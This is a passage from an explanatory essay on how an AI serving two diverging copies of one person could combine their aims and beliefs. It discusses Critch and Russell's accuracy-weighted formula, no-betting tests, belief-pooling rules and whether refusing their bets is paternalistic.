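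The adapted rule goes wrong here because it gives the copies more weight for any difference between them, including differences unrelated to their aims. Ana-2's new memories may make her a separate person whose pain should count in full, but fighting malaria is still a single cause that both copies support. Ben has good reason to insist that the copies divide Ana's original weight for any aims they still share, even if they have little else in common.

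## Should a copy lose influence because it predicted worse?

Ben's share affects how much weight Ana's copies have together, but the copies must still decide whether the AI should give less weight to the one whose forecasts fail. If the policy must be Pareto-optimal by each principal's own beliefs, the theorem shows that weights must depend on how well each principal predicts, but the copies may not want that kind of optimality.

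### Why weight might follow accuracy

The simplest argument for letting a copy lose influence this way is consent. Alice and Bob each value the bet on the cake at 27 and an even split at 20. Each knows what the other believes, and nobody has tricked them, so if Bob ends up with no cake, he has lost a bet he chose to make.

Better terms also make a deal more likely. Critch told Filan that a mediator usually can't tell how well each party would do without a deal, so any change that makes the terms better for someone and worse for nobody raises the chance that everyone accepts. Suppose Alice's and Bob's alternatives are independent, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30. Each accepts an even split worth 20 two times in three, so both accept 44% of the time. If the offer is worth 27 to each, both accept 81% of the time. Critch cares about this because countries or companies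 that can't agree to share a powerful AI might fight over it. The argument matters less for copies, who can divide the savings if they fail to agree.

The AI's formula is hard to defend as a way to encourage good forecasting, because Ana-2 can't win back any weight by studying after she signs. A system that gives more weight to good forecasters might encourage people to forecast well before they sign, but each copy then benefits from knowing more than the other. That gives Ana-1 a reason to keep quiet about what she found in her boxes of cakes.

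### Critch's reservations

Critch told Filan that he takes the theorem as a description, not a recommendation, and that he expects the process it describes to produce many bad outcomes. He gave a hypothetical example about the podcast they were recording, in which the guest assumes that the recording company respects privacy and the host knows that it doesn't. The guest accepts terms he would have refused if he had known, and the cooperation results from what Critch called "my willingness to bet on my own false beliefs".

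The guest loses only once, but an AI that follows the formula settles a small bet at every step for as long as it runs, so a principal with inaccurate beliefs may keep losing influence. When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. He said everyone would be excited at first, because the policy would look good by their own beliefs, but some would later find that they had agreed to give up their influence. He described this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and said he didn't know the right balance.

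Filan pointed out that the stock market already rewards people for what they know. Critch answered that one problem with the market is that it concentrates resources in the institutions that predict best. Filan replied that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can buy a share of the whole market and still do reasonably well. Ana-2 could similarly protect herself by adopting Ana-1's forecasts, since equal forecasts keep the weights constant, but she would have to give up bets she expects to win.

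Critch's preferred remedy is for the principals to share information. An AI should leave people's preferences as they are, but people can improve one another's beliefs. He said this was completely missing from the paper. He could imagine people one day having a right to informed trade, much as they now have a right to education.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Many economists object to the consent argument itself. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) imagines a poor country that is considering a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people dislike the old way of life and hope the bridge will end it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this spurious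 unanimity and argues that it gives an outside decision-maker no reason either to build the bridge or to oppose it.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has an example closer to adopting an AI's policy, because people choose a rule for a later decision. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all agree that it should need a two-thirds majority to pass. Each side believes more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side.

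The bet on the cake has the same structure. Ana-1 wants the bet because she expects a red cake and wants to eat it, and Ana-2 wants the bet because she expects a green one. Mongin stresses that this can happen even when everyone is rational.

He also applies the objection to cases without any uncertainty, which seems to go too far. If Ana-1 swaps a banana for Ana-2's apple because their tastes have diverged, they have opposite reasons for the swap, but nothing is wrong with it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish tastes from beliefs. Two people who swap fruit can both be right about what they like, but two people who bet on the price of oil because one gives a high price a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3 can't both be right.

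### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter standard for calling a new arrangement an improvement. Everyone affected must prefer it given their own beliefs, as in the usual definition. There must also be at least one set of probabilities, even if nobody holds it, under which they would all prefer the new arrangement.

Ana-1 prefers the bet on the cake to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Ana-2 prefers it only if that probability is below 1/3. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the bet doesn't count as an improvement, even though both copies want it.

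The insurance against illness passes. Let q be the chance that Ana-1 is the copy who falls ill. Insurance is worth 16q to her, and keeping half the money is worth 8q + 7(1 − q), so she prefers the insurance if q is above 47%. By the same calculation, Ana-2 prefers it if q is below 53%. Both copies therefore prefer the insurance if q is between 47% and 53%. They can insure each other even if each thinks she is more likely to fall ill, because both would benefit without that disagreement.

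Any plan for the malaria money that both copies prefer automatically passes the test. They want the same lives saved, so if a plan looks better to Ana-1 given her probabilities, it would also look better to Ana-2 given Ana-1's probabilities. The test therefore lets the copies agree on a plan for the shared cause while disagreeing about the facts, and it blocks only deals in which one copy loses comfort because of the other's mistake.

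Without such a test, a broker could profit from the copies' disagreement. If Ana-1 is 90% sure of red and Ana-2 is 90% sure of green, each expects to gain €800 from a €1,000 bet, so the broker could charge each €700 to arrange it. Doubling the stake would double the fee. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) uses a no-betting condition to exclude such revenue, and extends the condition to decisions made in sequence.

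The test has a loophole because it allows any probabilities. Suppose the copies add a clause to the bet under which each gets something worth 1,000 if the cake is blue. Both are certain that it won't be, but if blue were likely, both would prefer this bet to an even split, so the bet now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a possibility in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss, and say that the possibilities to include must be chosen carefully.

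The test also gives the AI no reason to cancel a bet the copies have already adopted. As long as both remain confident, neither prefers an even split.

### Judging the bet by every reasonable belief

Such a bet does fail a rival test. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure it was natural down, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

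Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of the people's beliefs as reasonable. They call a plan inferior if another plan gives a higher expected total utility under all of these beliefs. The bet on the cake gives the copies a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and an even split gives them 40, so the bet is inferior.

They also have a version that doesn't involve adding up utilities. It requires that, under every reasonable belief, some alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If red has a 90% chance, the bet is worth 27 to Ana-1 and 3 to Ana-2. The AI could instead ignore the colour and give Ana-1 the whole cake with a probability of 70%, and otherwise halve it. That would be worth 27 to Ana-1 and 6 to Ana-2. A similar alternative exists for every other probability.

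If the AI uses the version that adds up utilities, it could even impose a plan that neither copy wants. Suppose the copies know that exactly one of them will fall ill, but each thinks her own chance is only 40%. Each values the insurance at 6.4 and keeping half the money at 7.4, so both refuse the insurance. Yet the insurance gives a total utility of 16 whoever falls ill, while dividing the money gives 15. Brunnermeier and colleagues make a similar argument for seat-belt laws when drivers know the accident rate but expect the accidents to happen to other people. The insurance would fail the no-betting test because the copies don't want it.

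Their criterion may give no answer about how to spend the malaria money. If Ana-1 is 75% confident in the vaccine and Ana-2 is 25% confident, the vaccine saves 250 expected lives by Ana-1's estimate and 150 by Ana-2's, while bed nets save 200.

A weighted average can also give a wrong answer. If each copy has read about a separate successful trial, both are 75% confident, so any weighted average is also 75%. At that confidence the vaccine is expected to save 250 lives, and an alternative that saves 265 for certain looks better. But someone who had read both reports would be 90% confident and would expect the vaccine to save 280. Gilboa and colleagues have a similar reason for not restricting their own test to averages of people's beliefs, which is that once we know somebody is wrong, we can't rule out that everybody is.

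### Is it paternalistic to refuse the bet?

Both tests can stop people from doing something they want to do. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks whether society should ever try to prevent a trade between two investors who both know they are trading only because their beliefs differ, if the trade harms nobody else. One could argue that adults have as much right to act on their beliefs as on their tastes.

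Gilboa and colleagues reject that view and think it is weakest when an institution manages other people's money. A pension fund couldn't excuse a poor return by saying it had adopted unusually hopeful beliefs on its members' behalf. Ana's AI manages the copies' savings too, so it shouldn't place bets between them on its own initiative. The comparison with a pension fund is weaker if both copies have asked the AI to place the bets.

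Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that each person in such a bet expects it to harm the other. Ana-1 expects to gain 7 and Ana-2 to lose 17, while Ana-2 expects to gain 7 and Ana-1 to lose 17. Each is therefore agreeing to something she thinks will hurt the other copy more than it helps her. This is a good reason for either copy to decline, but a weaker reason for the AI to overrule them, since the loser accepted the risk, as in any ordinary bet. The AI has a stronger case for overruling them when the policy lasts for life, because a losing copy can't stop betting.

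There is also a formal argument for leaving people alone. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* lists three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- The regulator allows any trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated trades of that sort separately, it allows them all together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them separately.

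Only a policy of allowing everything satisfies all three conditions, so anyone who wants to stop the copies' bet has to give up at least one of them.

### Combining aims and beliefs separately

The AI could avoid bets between the copies by combining their aims separately from their beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante describe several proposals of this kind. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler suggested that a decision-maker should respect unanimity only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events involved. A decision-maker who follows this rule must use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs.

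Taking an ordinary average of the copies' beliefs before a Bayesian update can give a different result from taking it afterward. If the copies are at 75% and 25%, the average is 50%, and one more good trial would raise that to 75%. But if each copy updates on the trial first, they reach 90% and 50%, and the average is 70%. Critch and Russell's AI removes the mismatch by moving weight to Ana-1, which also changes how much weight it gives her comfort.

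Franz Dietrich's rule removes it without changing any weights. The rule takes a weighted sum of people's aims and a geometric average of their beliefs. For a yes-or-no question with two equally weighted people, the AI multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 combine to even odds, or 50%. After a good trial, the copies' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which combine to 3 to 1, or 75%.

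| How the AI forms its belief | One good trial, one bad | Same, plus a good trial the AI sees | Two separate good trials | Do the weights on comfort move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with fixed weights | 50% | 70% | 75% | No |
| Critch and Russell's formula | 50% | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Dietrich's geometric average | 50% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Shared prior and pooled evidence | 50% | 75% | 90% | No |

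Dietrich's rule still loses information when the copies have separate evidence for the same conclusion. It also counts the twenty boxes of cakes the copies opened as only ten, so one more red cake raises the AI's probability of red from 50% to 54% instead of the correct 52%.

Pivato prefers to leave the group's beliefs open. He restricts the Pareto principle to preferences that survive as evidence accumulates. Suppose the copies watch the cake factory until both think 60% of its cakes are red. The bet is then worth 18 to Ana-1 and 12 to Ana-2, so neither wants it any more, and their earlier agreement to bet doesn't count. The restricted principle still implies that the AI should maximise a weighted sum of utilities. As Pivato and Tchouante put it, deciding how to weigh people is an ethical problem and deciding what to believe is an epistemic one, and one theorem needn't solve both. Ana's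 policy from before the split also separated the two problems.

Keeping the full Pareto principle instead could force the AI to ignore one of the copies completely. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others without settling on one. He assumes that each person cares about something that matters to nobody else, as each copy does about her own comfort. A decision-maker who respects every unanimous preference must then ignore somebody completely, unless there is at least one set of probabilities that everyone finds most plausible. This holds even if the probabilities they find most plausible differ only slightly.

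The AI can therefore respect both copies at the split, when they find the same probabilities most plausible. It may no longer be able to do so once one copy sees something that the other doesn't, but it can again after they share their evidence. The result doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's AI because that AI doesn't use one fixed set of values. It gives more weight to Ana-1's comfort after a red cake than after a green one.

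Even shared beliefs may not be enough if they are vague. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who accept a range of probabilities and withhold judgement when the range doesn't settle a question. Suppose Ana never had a precise view about cakes and both copies inherit a range of 20% to 80% for red. At 80% the bet is worth 24 to Ana-1, so she can't say that an even split is at least as good. At 20% the same is true of Ana-2. Both therefore decline to endorse the even split, although it gives the higher total at every probability in the range. Kurata and Nakamura propose respecting such agreement only where people's tastes don't conflict. For Ana's copies, that would cover the malaria money but not their own comfort.

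### The belief that copies could share

*Robust Social Planning* (2025) asks which belief a planner should choose when people's beliefs conflict and may be distorted. All of these proposals have to work around that difficulty. For copies, a good candidate is the prior they shared at the split, updated on everything that either of them has seen since. Strangers may have no such neutral belief. If the AI uses this belief for both copies, P₁ and P₂ are equal and the weights stay constant. This also closes the loophole in the no-betting test, because the copies can no longer pick whatever probabilities make their deal look good.

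Sometimes the AI can work out this belief from the copies' opinions alone. If their private evidence is independent once we know the answer, Bayes' rule gives

pooled probability ∝ P₁ × P₂ / P,

where P is the shared prior. When both copies are 75% confident in the vaccine, this gives 0.75 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.125 for "better" and 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125 for "not better", which rescale to 90% and 10%. Strangers can't use the formula, because they have no shared prior to divide by.

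An example from Mongin shows why the AI should still ask for the evidence itself. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Each copy privately draws one and puts it back, and the AI wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (zero counts as even). Both copies draw white, so the number is even. But each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a 10% chance, and any average of their opinions is also 10%. The formula is even further off, at about 0.3%, because the draws are not independent once we know whether the number was even. Yet only a copy that had drawn white would say 10%, so the AI can infer that both did and that the number was certainly even.

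If the copies differ only in their evidence, using this belief largely answers the objection that the AI is being paternalistic. The AI is working out what Ana-2 would believe, by her own standards, if she had also seen what Ana-1 saw, rather than replacing her judgement with an expert's. It can also tell her what Ana-1 saw. Copies with equally strong, opposite clues about the cake no longer want to bet once they hear both, so the AI doesn't have to refuse them anything.

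This approach breaks one of the conditions for a consistent regulator. Two copies who are both 75% confident might want a deal that suits them at 75% but not at 90%. An AI that knew about both trials would be 90% confident, so it would object even though the copies' beliefs were identical. The condition seems reasonable only if the regulator knows no more than the traders do.

The AI could again be accused of paternalism if a copy hears all the evidence and still disagrees. Ana-2 might say that she has thought hard about Ana's old assumptions and no longer accepts them. The shared prior is neutral between the copies, but it may be wrong. If Ana was almost certain that vaccines never work, the prior misleads both copies equally, and the copy who abandons it may be wiser. The prior also isn't neutral towards Ben, who never held it, so the AI would need something like the no-betting test for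 deals with him.

### Luck, poor reasoning and tampering

The case for moving the weights is weakest when both copies reasoned equally well but one was unlucky in what she saw. Suppose the AI has already shifted weight to Ana-1 when the copies compare what they found. She keeps that weight under the policy. But both copies accepted the policy because of beliefs they would have given up after one conversation, so the AI has good reason to restore equal weights from then on. Taking back comforts that Ana-1 has already enjoyed would be harder to justify.

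Poor reasoning is harder to deal with, because copies may still disagree after sharing their evidence. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders each hold five units of a good whichever of three outcomes occurs. They receive the same public information but update on it differently. One now wants more in the second outcome and less in the other two, and the other wants the reverse, so they trade and both take on risk they didn't have before.

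If Ana-2 has heard everything and still wants to bet, she has a better claim to be allowed to bet. She might learn from losing, and she may resent an AI that treats her as a child. But the AI can respect her choice without adopting the theorem's policy. It could keep the weights constant and let each copy stake some of her own comfort money, which would limit her losses and let her stop. Under the theorem's policy, a copy who never learns can lose almost all her weight. If a head injury has impaired her reasoning, that policy would also leave her with less money for her comfort when she might need more.

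Tampering invalidates Ana-2's consent, because she agrees to the policy based on a belief that somebody else planted. It also undermines the test Brunnermeier and colleagues propose, since an average of the copies' beliefs includes the planted one. If somebody has misled both copies in the same way, every average is wrong. The AI should go back to the shared prior and what the copies really saw. If Ana-1 did the tampering, giving her more weight would reward her for it.

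The AI often won't be able to tell which of these explanations is correct. Duffie raises a similar doubt about whether regulators could distinguish trades based on differing beliefs from trades that protect people against risk. When it can't tell, the AI should keep the weights constant as the safer default. If Ana-2 was unlucky, injured or deceived, changing the weights would penalise her for something that wasn't her fault. If she was merely stubborn, constant weights deny her a bet she could still make with her own money.
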